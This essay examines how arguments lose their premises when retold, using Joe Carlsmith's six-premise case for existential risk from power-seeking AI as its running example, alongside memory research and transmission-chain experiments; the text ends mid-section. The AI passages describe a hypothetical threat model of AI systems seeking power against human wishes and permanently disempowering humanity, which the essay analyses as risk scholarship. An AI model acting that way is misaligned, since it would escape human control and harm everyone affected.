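# Whether Conclusions Outlast Their Premises When Arguments Are Retold

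## The parts of an argument and what a retelling can drop

An argument is a set of claims in which some give reasons to accept another. People seldom repeat a long argument in full. Someone reads a report and describes it to a colleague, the colleague mentions it at dinner, and a guest repeats what she remembers a week later. By then the reasons may have been lost, even though people are still repeating the claim they supported. Psychologists, students of cultural evolution (the field that treats cultural change as an evolutionary process) and researchers who work with language models have all studied how material changes as it is passed on. Their results bear on whether people who hold a conclusion can still say why, and whether they can tell if it is any good.

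A premise is a claim that an argument relies on but does not prove. An intermediate step is a claim that follows from premises and helps support the conclusion, which is the claim the whole argument is for. For example, a bridge closes on Sundays and is the only road to the station. Today is Sunday, so the bridge is closed, and therefore nobody can drive to the station. "The bridge is closed" is an intermediate step. Someone who remembers only "nobody can drive to the station" has a bare conclusion, which is a conclusion that someone holds or passes on without the premises and steps that supported it. It may be true, but on Monday this person will have no way to tell that it no longer is.

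Whether a claim counts as a premise or an intermediate step depends on how much of the argument one examines. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, set out the usual case that advanced AI could destroy humanity as three main claims. One is that superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals. Grace listed separate reasons for each claim, and the reasons for this one include the economic value of goal-directed behaviour. Someone who hears only the three claims will take them for premises, although they are intermediate steps in Grace's outline.

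### Carlsmith's six premises

A longer argument from the same field is a useful running example because its author numbered its parts and gave each a probability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he meant, loosely, an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what gaining power would do for them. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

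| | By 2070: | Probability, given the premises above it | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
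| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage above $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column gives the running product of the probabilities, and Carlsmith rounded the final product to about 5 percent. The probabilities can be multiplied because each one after the first is conditional on the premises before it. The 65 percent for premise 4, for example, is the chance of trillion-dollar damage if premises 1 to 3 hold. Carlsmith's figures put the chance that premises 1 to 4 all hold at 13.5 percent, but the 65 percent quoted alone sounds like a forecast that such damage is more likely than not.

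The product ranged from about 1 percent with low inputs to about 40 percent with high ones, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He noted that the product is a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power without every premise being true. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, and in a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future. He did not tie the 2025 figure to 2070 or to the six premises.

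### Three ways to retell it

A retelling that keeps every premise might run like this:

> By 2070 it will probably be possible to build AI systems that can plan, understand how useful power would be to them, and outperform us at the tasks that bring it. If so, many people will have strong reasons to build them. It may be much harder to build systems that never seek power against our wishes than systems that do but seem good enough to use. People could then deploy some of the power-seeking systems, which could cause enormous damage. The damage could grow until people permanently lose control, and that would ruin humanity's future. Carlsmith first estimated the probability of all of this at about 5 percent, and later raised it to above 10 percent.

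A retelling that keeps a single causal reason is much shorter:

> Carlsmith thinks AI could take over because more power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal will try to get power.

And a retelling that keeps only the conclusion:

> Carlsmith puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at more than 10 percent.

The single-reason version conveys something important and feels like an explanation, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a system or that people will fail to stop it. It supports the claim that the system would try, but the listener has to assume that it would succeed. The bare version also omits the date and the kind of catastrophe, so a listener cannot tell what would count against it.

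Even the full version leaves out the reasons for each premise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) restated the six premises with a label for each. He pointed out that the usual defences of two of them, the premises about the difficulty of building safe systems and about power-seeking, appeal to instrumental convergence, which is not on the list. This is the claim that power is useful for so many goals that agents with very different aims will pursue it. A reader could copy all six premises faithfully and never learn that the usual defences of two of them rely on the same claim. Thorstad also stated the premises unconditionally, as he noted in a footnote. That does no harm for his purposes, but anyone who reattached Carlsmith's probabilities to the premises in that form would misread most of those probabilities.

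Actual retellings fall between these models. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a reader's distillation that Stephen McAleese re-edited for an online forum, goes through all six premises but substitutes the reader's own probabilities (75, 90, 55, 85, 50 and 90 percent), which multiply to about 14 percent. It also changes some of the reasons. Carlsmith doubted premise 2 mainly because planning and strategic awareness might not be that useful or necessary for *many* tasks. In the distillation, the doubt is that they might not be useful or necessary for *any* task. That is much less likely, and the reader gave it 10 percent, while Carlsmith gave his own doubt 20 percent.

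When Carlsmith condensed his own report, he left out parts of the argument, and not because he had forgotten them. His forum post *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* offers three paragraphs from his conclusion as an "even shorter version". They keep the first five premises in order but replace most of the probabilities with words such as "plausible". The sixth premise is no longer a separate step. His team at Open Philanthropy had an even briefer summary of the hypotheses it was studying: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

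Numbers also circulate without supporting arguments. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews. They may have long arguments for those figures, but someone who reads only the figures gets none of the reasoning.

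The same argument can be divided into premises in more than one way, so counting what a retelling has lost takes judgment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table matching Carlsmith's premises to a different list of "closely related" but not identical claims. One of them is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Someone who retold the argument from that list could omit this claim and still give all six of Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith himself wrote a three-premise version with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again comes to about 5 percent. It has no premise about incentives, so he lowered the figure for the difficulty of building safe systems from 40 to 35 percent to compensate. He warned that using few premises can hide how many separate conditions the conclusion depends on.

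### How a retelling chain works

Comparing published summaries shows that retellings differ, but each summariser chose the task and could look back at the original. A retelling chain, in which each participant's version becomes the next participant's material, gives experimenters more control. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) review this method, which they call a transmission chain, in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*. The material can be a text, the solution to a task or a physical object.

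To run a chain on Carlsmith's argument, an experimenter would have one person read a statement of it, take the page away, and ask for the argument in that person's own words. Each later person would do the same with only the previous person's version. Each position in the chain is called a generation. The experimenter would then record which premises each generation's version includes and whether it includes the conclusion.

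Researchers run many chains in parallel because one careless participant can ruin a single chain. Comparing chains also helps to separate random error from bias. In one model that Derex and colleagues describe, each toolmaker tries to copy the size of the previous maker's handaxe but cannot see differences of less than about 3 percent. Some chains drift towards larger axes and others towards smaller ones, so the average size stays the same while the spread widens. Kempe and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people to resize pictures of handaxes. If different chains of retold arguments lost different premises, that would suggest similar random error. If nearly every chain lost the same premise, that would suggest a bias related to the premise itself or to what people bother to repeat.

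Even then, the chain alone would not show at what stage the premise was lost. A participant may never have taken it in, may have forgotten it, or may have remembered it and left it out, and telling these apart takes extra tests. Critics of the design also object that people outside the laboratory often hear about something several times from several sources. Derex and colleagues cite an experiment that gives this objection some support, in which material was preserved better when participants learned once from each of two people than when they learned twice from one.

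Passing something along a chain of people can improve it. Derex and colleagues ran 53 chains of four people on a computer task in which players combine simple tools into more complex ones. Each player inherited the previous player's record of successful recipes, and scores rose from one generation to the next. In other experiments in their review, solutions improved along a chain even though participants did not correctly understand why they worked, because selectively copying whatever succeeded was enough. These results may not carry over well to arguments like Carlsmith's, since nobody can test a conclusion about 2070 the way a player can test a recipe.

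### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

When someone is said to "know" an argument, the word can cover at least four abilities.

- **Stating the conclusion.** A person can report that Carlsmith sees a risk above 10 percent. This requires neither agreement nor any idea of his reasons.
- **Listing the premises.** A person can write down the six claims, perhaps by rote.
- **Judging whether the premises support the conclusion.** This includes seeing that the probabilities are conditional, and noticing where the reasoning needs more than it has. Thorstad's main complaint is of this kind. From the fact that power would help an agent reach its goals, he argues, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, still less that it will do so to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and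 the rule of law.
- **Answering an objection.** Some readers of Carlsmith's draft worried that splitting a claim into many stages drives the final probability down artificially, since people hesitate to give any stage a very high number. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith granted that the worry was real, replied that leaving a claim whole can obscure how many things it requires, and pointed to an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises.

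A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A student may recite six premises but have no answer to Thorstad. A philosopher reading the argument may find the weak inference in minutes but be unable to list the premises a month later. Someone else may defend the conclusion well with reasons that Carlsmith never gave.

A study of one of these abilities does not measure the others. A survey that asks people how likely an AI catastrophe is collects their conclusions. A free-recall test, in which people write down whatever they remember, measures whether they can list the premises, but people who score low may still judge premises well when they can see them. Retelling chains usually measure what people choose to write for the next person, which may be less than they could list if asked. To learn whether people can defend a conclusion, a researcher has to raise an objection and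 assess their reply.

Carlsmith's team aimed for the more demanding abilities. In his 2025 post, Carlsmith recalled the team's goal that a thoughtful reader who did not trust its staff could still follow its views on AI, and then either accept them or say where they went wrong. The team also expected that most of its potential audience would never engage with the work this way.

### Erosion and reconstruction

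One of two rival expectations is that an argument's reasons gradually get lost in retelling. People tend to remember the meaning of a text longer than its details, they have limited patience for passing things on, and when one teller omits a premise, the next doesn't hear it.

Suppose an argument has six premises and a conclusion, and each of these claims has a 90 percent chance of surviving each retelling, independently of the others. The conclusion has a 73 percent chance of still being there after three retellings, while the chance that all six premises are still there is only 15 percent. Every claim is equally memorable in this example, so the full argument is more likely to be lost only because it has more parts.

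The second expectation is that people who understand an argument can fill in a missing step by reconstruction, working it out from their own understanding instead of recalling it. A listener who hears only that power helps with almost any goal may ask why anyone would build such a system, or why people would not switch it off, and so arrive at something like premises 2 and 5.

In the example, a teller might also restore a premise missing from the version she received. If she does so with probability *r*, and a premise already present survives with probability *q*, the share of chains containing that premise settles at *r* / (1 − *q* + *r*). With *q* at 90 percent, the share falls towards zero if tellers never restore the premise, but levels off at 75 percent if *r* is 30 percent. The two expectations can therefore assume the same rate of forgetting and still differ on how many chains eventually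 contain the premise. Real values of *r* would presumably vary a great deal with the teller and the premise.

A step that someone rebuilds may also differ from the original. Many people might explain how AI systems could get out of control by citing a sudden leap in machine intelligence, one of the routes in Grace's outline. Carlsmith deliberately avoided making his argument depend on such a leap. An experimenter who checks retellings against his six premises would count the leap as an error, while one who checks only for a reasonable route to the conclusion might give full credit.

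## Why memory keeps the point of a text longer than its details

To retell an argument, a person must first take it in and remember some of it. Psychologists have studied this stage closely, mostly with materials much simpler than Carlsmith's six premises, such as word lists, pairs of sentences and coloured sticks. Much of this work concerns fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain how memory and reasoning are related. They distinguish a verbatim trace, the memory of exact words, numbers or other details, from gist, the meaning a person takes from them.

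*Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* gives the example of a word list with "pine", "oak" and "willow". A tester later asks someone who read the list whether "maple" was on it. A reader with a verbatim trace remembers the exact words and can say no, but one who remembers only the gist, that the list named a few trees, may well say yes.

### Two traces of the same sentence

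*A new intuitionism* (Reyna, 2012) argues that people store a text's wording and its meaning separately and at roughly the same time, and later retrieve and forget them separately too. Gist can seem to be what remains once the details have worn away, and early psycholinguists similarly thought that readers extract the meaning from the wording and then discard the wording. Reyna calls this a "popular misconception".

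Some of her evidence comes from cases in which people have one trace without the other. When experimenters flash the word "doctor" too briefly for people to register it, those people still process the word "nurse" faster afterwards. They have picked up some of the meaning without any usable memory of the word. Nonsense syllables have no meaning, so people can store only the syllables themselves, which they forget quickly. People sometimes wrongly "recognise" a similar syllable, but these errors are unstable over time, while errors that come from shared meaning persist.

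Reyna and Kiernan (1994), in *Development of Gist Versus Verbatim Memory in Sentence Recognition*, tested children's memory for sentences about spatial and linear relationships. A child might learn "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table", which together imply a sentence the child was not given, "The bird is under the table". If gist were derived from verbatim memory, children who recognised the original sentences should have been more likely to accept the implied one as familiar. There was no such relationship shortly after the children learned the sentences, but there was after a week, which Reyna attributes to the children now using gist to judge both. When repetition and immediate testing strengthened memory for the wording, children who recognised the originals were less likely to accept the implied sentence, because they could use their memory of the originals to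 reject it.

The statement that the bird is under the table is the conclusion of an argument with two premises. After a week, the children accepted the premises and the conclusion alike because all three fitted the situation they remembered, so they had no good way to tell what they had learned from what they had worked out.

Other experiments also show the difference in forgetting rates. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues had people read brief texts and tested them after delays of up to four days with original sentences, paraphrases, inferences and new sentences. In their model, memory for the wording and memory for the meaning decay at different rates. Some memory theorists doubt that separate rates are necessary and have proposed a single forgetting curve for both. That dispute is about mechanism, and even with a single curve, a person could remember the meaning after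 forgetting the wording if the memory of the meaning was stronger to begin with.

In Reyna and Brainerd's theory, readers store the gist of a passage in parallel with its details, rather than deriving it from stored details. A reader can therefore get the point while storing very little of the passage's sentences. Some people who can state a conclusion but seem to have forgotten a premise may hardly have stored the premise in the first place.

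According to the theory, a witness reports what really happened from verbatim traces soon after an event, but later has to rely on gist. A false memory that fits the meaning of the event comes from gist both times. Reyna therefore predicts that, other things being equal, true reports will be *less* consistent between interviews than false ones of this kind. Similarly, a person who rebuilt a missing step in an argument from her general understanding might repeat it steadily for years, and her consistency would not be evidence that the author wrote it.

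### The simplest meaning that will do

People usually store several gists of the same material, from the meaning of a single sentence to inferences that draw on their knowledge of the world. According to Reyna, adults prefer to reason with the simplest gist that lets them do the task, and use more exact representations only if they have to. For numbers, the simplest gist is a category, such as some money or no money. If the options fall into the same category, people compare them as more or less, and only then turn to finer distinctions.

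A choice between two rescue plans shows how this works. One plan saves some people for certain, and the other may save more but may save nobody. In the simplest terms, the choice is between saving some and possibly saving none, and the certain option looks better. If people had to calculate with exact numbers to show this preference, then deleting the numbers should remove it. Reyna reports that deleting numbers from such problems makes framing effects larger. (A framing effect is a change in people's choices when a problem describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses.)

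The gist of a number also depends on what it is about. A 20 percent chance is low for rain but high for a heart attack. One reader could remember Carlsmith's first estimate, a roughly 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, as "unlikely" and another as "alarmingly high", and both would have remembered its meaning as they understood it. At the simplest level, his later estimate of more than 10 percent has the same gist as the first, that there is some risk. A reader who remembered only that would not notice he had changed his mind.

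Corbin, Reyna and colleagues (2015), in *How Reasoning, Judgment, and Decision Making are Colored by Gist-based Intuition*, say that people rely more on gist as they gain experience and expertise. People who do not understand what they are told fall back on the wording, as Reyna says patients do when they first receive a rare diagnosis. So exact repetition can indicate poor understanding. A newcomer to AI risk who recites "APS systems" and "65 percent" may know less about the argument than a specialist who has forgotten both.

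### Remembering premises and drawing inferences

It seems obvious that people must remember premises to reason from them. The standard test of this idea with children is transitive inference. A child learns that stick A is longer than stick B and that B is longer than C, then says whether A or C is longer. In an informal survey of developmental researchers, 71 percent expected at least a moderate correlation between remembering the two comparisons and answering correctly.

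In 1971, Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso trained young children until they could reliably remember the premises of a problem. Children as young as four then solved problems that children usually fail until they are seven or eight, which suggested that poor memory had been holding them back.

In 1984, Brainerd and Johannes Kingma reported something different. In their experiments, and in their reanalyses of earlier ones, children who remembered the premises were no more likely than other children to draw the correct inference. Bouwmeester, Vermunt and Sijtsma (2007), in *Development and individual differences in transitive reasoning*, state the result as an equation. If *T* is a correct transitive inference and *M* is correct memory for the premises, then

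*P*(*T* | *M*) = *P*(*T*).

The left side is the chance of a correct inference among children who remember the premises, and the right side is the chance among all children. Brainerd and Kingma's explanation was that children relied on a gist such as "things get bigger toward the right", which gives the answer without any memory of the separate comparisons. *Explaining “Memory Free” Reasoning* extends the claim to children's mathematical and pragmatic inferences, but allows that accurate reasoning sometimes depends on accurate memory. Mental arithmetic is one such case, because remembering only that two numbers were large is not enough to add them.

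Chapman and Lindenberger (1992), in *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning*, objected that the children in these experiments could answer more easily by using the positions of the sticks, which stood in front of them in order of length. A child who noticed that the longer stick was always on the right could compare any two without the premises that the memory questions were about. Reyna and Brainerd replied that using the row doesn't show that a child can't reason transitively, just as using a scratch pad doesn't show that someone can't add. Chapman and Lindenberger thought the row was more like a heap of objects for each number, which lets a child find the sum by counting instead of adding.

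They therefore reanalysed an experiment of their own in which position gave no clue to the answer. The 120 children, from the first three grades, saw coloured sticks two at a time. The experimenter checked whether they remembered which stick in each pair was longer, corrected any mistakes and checked again. Then the children compared the two sticks at the ends of the series, with the tips hidden, and explained their answers. Other tasks used balls of different weights.

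The results seemed at first to support Brainerd and Kingma. On four of the five tasks, memory and inference had no statistically detectable relationship. On the task with four balls, 61 of the 94 children who remembered every premise were right (65 percent), as were 16 of the 26 who did not (62 percent). Only the task with three sticks showed a clear difference, with 80 of the 103 children who remembered every premise right, compared with 7 of the 17 who did not.

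The children's explanations complicate this. Across the five tasks, children justified 115 answers by citing all the premises, such as saying with three sticks that A had beaten B and B had beaten C. All 115 answers were correct and came from children who had passed the memory check for that task. Chapman and Lindenberger also showed how the usual statistical test could miss such children. With three balls, 34 of the 120 children, or 28 percent, explained their answers by citing all the premises. But most children remembered the premises and most answered correctly, so the two would often coincide by chance. Chapman and Lindenberger calculated that the test could be expected to detect reasoning from the premises only if at least 38 percent of the children did it.

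It is not surprising that all 34 children who cited the premises had passed the memory check, because a child who can cite every premise has probably just remembered them. Still, a child could have failed the check and then guessed or reconstructed the premises for the explanation, and none did. Among the other children, 38 of the 66 who remembered the premises answered correctly (58 percent), as did 12 of the 20 who did not (60 percent). Guessing between two balls would give about 50 percent, and memory makes no difference to a guess, so the similar success rates are weak evidence that these children were reasoning from gist.

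Bouwmeester and colleagues later tested 409 Dutch schoolchildren on a computer with series of five sticks. In each of twelve tasks, the children saw the four neighbouring pairs, then answered four questions about those pairs and three about pairs they had not seen together. The researchers fitted a statistical model that grouped patterns of answers by how well a child seemed to remember the premises and how much of the overall order the child seemed to have grasped. The model gave these estimates for the easiest tasks, where the sticks stood in order and the pairs appeared in order:

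| What the child seemed to have | Correct on pairs already seen | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the premises nor the order | 38–59% | 50–56% |
| All the premises but not the order | 99–100% | 36–46% |
| Part of the order but not the premises | 94–97% | 94–97% |

Children who knew the premises but not the order did no better than guessing on new pairs, even though the premises were all they needed. Wright and Dowker, in *The role of cues to differential absolute size in children's transitive inferences*, found a related difference between six- and seven-year-olds. Both groups remembered the premises equally well overall, but the younger children relied more on how the objects looked.

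The bottom row of the table is an example of reconstruction. Those children could work out answers to questions about the premises from the order of the sticks. A memory test cannot distinguish this from remembering unless the order is hidden or misleading. However, both the percentages and the groups are estimates from a model, so nobody observed a particular child rebuilding a particular premise. Average scores over all the questions also fell from 75–79 percent on these tasks to 55–59 percent when the sticks stood in jumbled positions. The order helped a great deal when children could see it, but much less when they had to work it out from the pairs.

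### When remembering the details does harm

Brainerd and Reyna also found cases in which worse verbatim memory went with better reasoning. In the problems Reyna describes, the numbers suggested a wrong answer and the gist supported the right one. Removing the numbers and other background information let the children's exact memory of them fade and improved their reasoning. It helped most with people who tended to focus on superficial details. Better reasoning went with less accurate memory across the whole range of the data, not just in a few unusual results.

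A children's puzzle shows how forgetting details could make reasoning easier. A child is told that a farm has seven cows and three horses, then asked whether there are more cows or more animals. With the numbers fresh in mind, the child may compare seven with three and answer "cows". Without them, the child may find it easier to see that the cows are animals too.

Forgetting premises doesn't generally improve judgment. In the puzzle, the numbers are irrelevant and only the relation between cows and animals matters. Arguments contain details of this kind too. Someone who remembers Carlsmith's 65 percent estimate for trillion-dollar damage but forgets its condition can be misled, and might do better to forget the number as well. But the condition is also a detail, and a reader who forgets it can't correct the mistake.

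### Three operations for shortening an argument

A premise can disappear through summarising as well as forgetting, because a reader who wants a short version has to choose what to leave out. In 1978, Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk described three operations that turn a text into a summary. *Deletion* removes statements that are not needed to understand the rest. *Generalisation* replaces several specific items with a broader term that covers them. *Construction* replaces several statements with a new one that describes the larger situation they make up.

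Here is a short argument to try them on:

> The village well, the school well and the farm well all contained too much nitrate in March. A laboratory in the county town did the tests. All three wells draw on the same underground water as the new borehole. The borehole therefore probably contains too much nitrate as well, so the council should test it before connecting it to the mains.

Deletion removes the laboratory, since the rest makes sense without it. Generalisation turns the three wells into "the local wells". Construction can merge the test results and the shared source into a single statement, that the groundwater in the area is contaminated. The result is this:

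> The groundwater in the area is contaminated, so the council should test the new borehole before connecting it.

This is a good summary, and it still gives a reason, but it keeps an intermediate step in place of the premises behind it. "The groundwater is contaminated" follows, with some uncertainty, from three measurements and a fact about where the wells get their water. In the summary, it looks like something the council simply knows. If the laboratory's instrument were found to be faulty, a reader of the original would see that this weakened the argument, but a reader of the summary would not know that the news had anything to do with the borehole.

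A second shortening might give "The water there is contaminated", which is worse because it drops the recommendation and a listener could easily think the council has tested the borehole and found nitrate.

The deletion rule also helps preserve essential premises, provided that the reader can see what depends on them. Anyone who asks why three old wells are evidence about a new borehole will keep the sentence about the shared underground water. Someone who assumes that neighbouring wells always share their water may drop it as obvious. The omission is harmless if the next listener assumes the same thing, but a geologist who knows that the borehole reaches a deeper layer would want to know that the argument relied on shared water. Similarly, the usual defences of two of Carlsmith's premises depend on instrumental convergence, but a summariser working only from his list would have no reason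 to mention it.

### What counts as the gist of an argument

Whether the findings about sticks and sentences extend to arguments depends on what a person remembers when she remembers the gist. For a row of sticks, the gist is their order. The order of five sticks by length settles all ten pairwise comparisons, including the four premises, so a child who remembers it can rebuild everything she was told. If she remembers only the conclusion that B is longer than D, she knows one of the ten comparisons and nothing about C.

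In those experiments, the gist that let children do without the premises contained more than the conclusion. Some other arguments have a gist like this. For example, to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one can pair the first with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Unlike someone who remembers only the answer, 5,050, someone who remembers "pair them from the ends" can reconstruct the calculation and can also add the numbers from 1 to 200.

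No single idea in Carlsmith's argument would let a listener reconstruct all its steps. "Power helps with almost any goal" comes closest, but she could not use it to work out whether anyone will be able to build the systems he describes by 2070. The figure of "more than 10 percent" would help her even less, since many different arguments could end there.

Readers of the same argument may also come away with different gists. Reyna holds that what information means to a person depends partly on their life history and culture, and that people usually encode several meanings at once. After reading Carlsmith, one person may remember the conclusion that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Another may remember the main reason, about the usefulness of power, but be vague about how likely he thought the outcome was. A third may remember only that the argument was about AI and was worrying. That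 reader could sincerely report that Carlsmith predicts disaster, although he first put the chance at about one in twenty. All three have lost the details and kept some of the meaning, but only the second could begin to explain why anyone should believe the conclusion.

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts only that a reader will rely on the simplest of these gists that is good enough for the task. The mood is enough for deciding whether to click on another article about AI. She needs the conclusion to choose a side in a conversation. To answer Thorstad, she needs some grasp of how the claim that power is useful is supposed to lead to the claim that AI systems will seek it. A reader who has only faced the easier tasks may not discover that she lacks this grasp until someone objects. Even then, her silence would be ambiguous, because she may have judged the premises carefully when she read them and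 later remembered her verdict but not the reasons for it.

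## Experiments in which stories and event descriptions are passed along a chain

The memory experiments tested one person at a time, while retelling chains let researchers study what happens when one person's memory becomes the next person's source. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method and published his results in 1932. Researchers have since used it with material ranging from ghost stories to medical research.

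### Bartlett's folk tales

*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews Bartlett's chains, in which each participant retold the material from memory. Bartlett used Native American folk tales, descriptions of sporting events and other passages, including some arguments. As people passed them on, the texts became much shorter, until little more than the gist remained.

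Participants also changed what they kept. The folk tales contained supernatural events that made no sense to Bartlett's English participants, who dropped them or replaced them with more familiar ones. The stories became more coherent and closer to what the participants already knew. Bartlett concluded that remembering is mainly reconstruction, in which people keep an overall impression and rebuild the rest around a schema, their general knowledge of how such things usually go.

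Schemas can also help people retell a text accurately. In Bartlett's chains, people reproduced folk tales more accurately than any of his other material, and he thought this was because people already know how a typical story is put together. If a hero sets out to find a ring and in the next sentence gives it to the king, a reader can infer that he found it. Mesoudi and Whiten also cite Rubin's 1995 argument that many oral tales have lasted for generations because their abstract form makes them easy to rebuild.

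But strange material sometimes survives retelling. In 2001, Barrett and Nyhof compared ordinary items with items that broke a few basic expectations about objects, living things or minds. A ghost is an example of the second kind because it has human intentions but can pass through walls. These mildly strange items survived retelling better than both ordinary items and items that were highly unusual but broke no basic expectation. Another group found that too many such elements make a story harder to remember. This kind of strangeness still depends on prior knowledge, since a ghost is surprising only to someone who expects walls to stop people. Bartlett's participants may have had trouble with the folk tales mainly because they could not connect the events to anything they knew, and less because the events were supernatural.

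### Scripts and the steps that readers supply

Psychologists later studied a narrower kind of schema called a script, which is shared knowledge of how a routine event goes. *The Representation of Scripts in Memory* (Abbott, Black and Smith, 1985) illustrates the idea with two short sequences. In one, George enters a department store, picks out some shoes and pays the cashier. Readers can easily supply the missing steps, such as finding the shoe department and trying the shoes on. In the other, George enters a doctor's office, orders a salad and takes careful notes. Readers can easily understand each sentence but have no script that connects them.

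People largely agree on what belongs in a script, the set of actions that make up an event such as going to a restaurant. In 1979, Bower, Black and Turner asked about 30 people to list the actions in such events. Only 3 to 4% of the actions they mentioned came from just one person. People who read stories based on scripts also falsely remembered reading typical actions that the stories had left out.

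Abbott and colleagues distinguished three levels in a script to find out which missing steps readers supply. The top level is the whole event, such as eating at a restaurant. Below it are scenes such as ordering, eating and paying, each made up of smaller actions such as looking at the menu. In their first experiment, 32 students read four stories about everyday events. For one scene in each story, the researchers varied whether the text mentioned the scene itself, one of its actions, both or neither. In the restaurant story, the scene sentence was "They ordered their meal" and the action sentence was "They discussed what they wanted to eat."

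After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the students rated from one to seven how likely it was that each statement in a list had been in the story. When a story mentioned only the action, their ratings for the missing scene moved 1.24 points towards certainty that they had read it. When it mentioned only the scene, their ratings for the missing action moved only 0.28 points. So students who read that the friends discussed what to eat were inclined to think they had also read that the friends ordered, but the reverse effect was small. Three of the four stories showed this pattern, which is too few to be confident that it holds for stories in general.

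The second experiment moved up a level, and readers made the inference in both directions. If they read that a man ate dinner at a fancy restaurant, they were more likely to think they had read that he ordered, and vice versa. The average shift was 0.93 points. A third experiment tested all three levels together and found the same pattern. Readers inferred the more general levels from the more specific ones, but when they went from general to specific, they inferred nothing more specific than the scenes.

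Abbott and colleagues suggest that this is because scenes are the most detailed level at which guesses are still useful. Almost everyone who eats at a restaurant orders something, but some people never look at the menu because they already know what they want. People watching someone may expect more detail than readers do. McDonough (2025) reports that knowing another person's goal affects which lower-level actions observers expect.

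If a retelling says only that two friends ate out, the next listener can restore the ordering and the paying, but not the discussion about what to have. In the simple model of restoration given earlier, the chance *r* that a teller restores a missing step would be fairly high for a scene and close to zero for a small action. The ratings can't be used to estimate *r*, because thinking one has read a sentence is different from including it in a retelling. A teller might also leave out the ordering because every listener can infer it. An experimenter who counted missing statements would then record a loss, even though listeners still knew that the friends had ordered.

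### From small actions to goals

In *The Hierarchical Transformation of Event Knowledge in Human Cultural Transmission*, Mesoudi and Whiten (2004) used retelling chains to study scripts. They passed descriptions of everyday events along chains and found that participants described the events at increasingly abstract levels. In his doctoral thesis, *The transmission and evolution of human culture*, Mesoudi (2005) calls this a "hierarchical bias" that turns low-level actions into higher-level goals.

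An invented example shows the kind of change involved:

> **Original:** They looked at the menu, talked about the fish and told the waitress what they wanted. When the food came, they ate it. Then they asked for the bill and left the money on the table.
>
> **A later version:** They ordered, ate and paid.
>
> **A still later version:** They had dinner at a restaurant.

Each version replaces several statements with a more general one, much like the operation Kintsch and van Dijk called construction. If participants had forgotten statements at random, the later versions would instead contain a few of the original actions, perhaps those involving the fish and the bill.

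Abbott and colleagues' experiments suggest why retellings might move in this direction. A reader who sees the small actions also infers the scene, and may later remember having read it. If she passes on only the scene, the next person is unlikely to restore the actions. The change from scenes to whole events should be easier to undo, because a listener who hears about the dinner can infer the ordering. Retellings might therefore permanently stop mentioning the menu but alternate between "they ordered, ate and paid" and "they had dinner".

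For most purposes, little is lost. Someone who hears that the friends had dinner knows roughly what happened and could describe it in some detail, though partly by guessing. But if one of them falls ill the next day, a doctor who wants to know whether she had the fish can't find out from the script, which includes only that she ate something.

Mesoudi also found that information about other people's relationships survived better than equivalent information that was not social. By analogy, news that two AI executives had fallen out over the dangers of the technology might survive retelling better than either one's reasons. Three other biases he expected, including one concerning status, did not appear. These null results make the positive ones somewhat more convincing, because they show that the method does not simply confirm whatever bias a researcher expects.

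### Medical abstracts cut to a single line

Bartlett's participants wrote from memory, so his results combine what they forgot with what they chose to omit. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) removed the need for memory by having workers recruited online shorten medical texts that stayed visible as they wrote. The originals were 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition.

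The first worker in each chain cut an abstract to about 1,000 characters, the next cut that version to 500, and later workers cut it to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, or roughly ten words. The researchers ran eight chains for each abstract. They told the workers to convey the most important information, as if telling another person about it.

Cutting a text from 2,000 characters to 64 removes information, however it is done. To separate this loss from the effect of repeated retelling, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had other workers shorten the original abstract directly to each length. The direct summaries were as long as those at the end of a chain, so a consistent difference between them would come from the intermediate versions. The researchers call this difference the "telephone effect", after the children's game.

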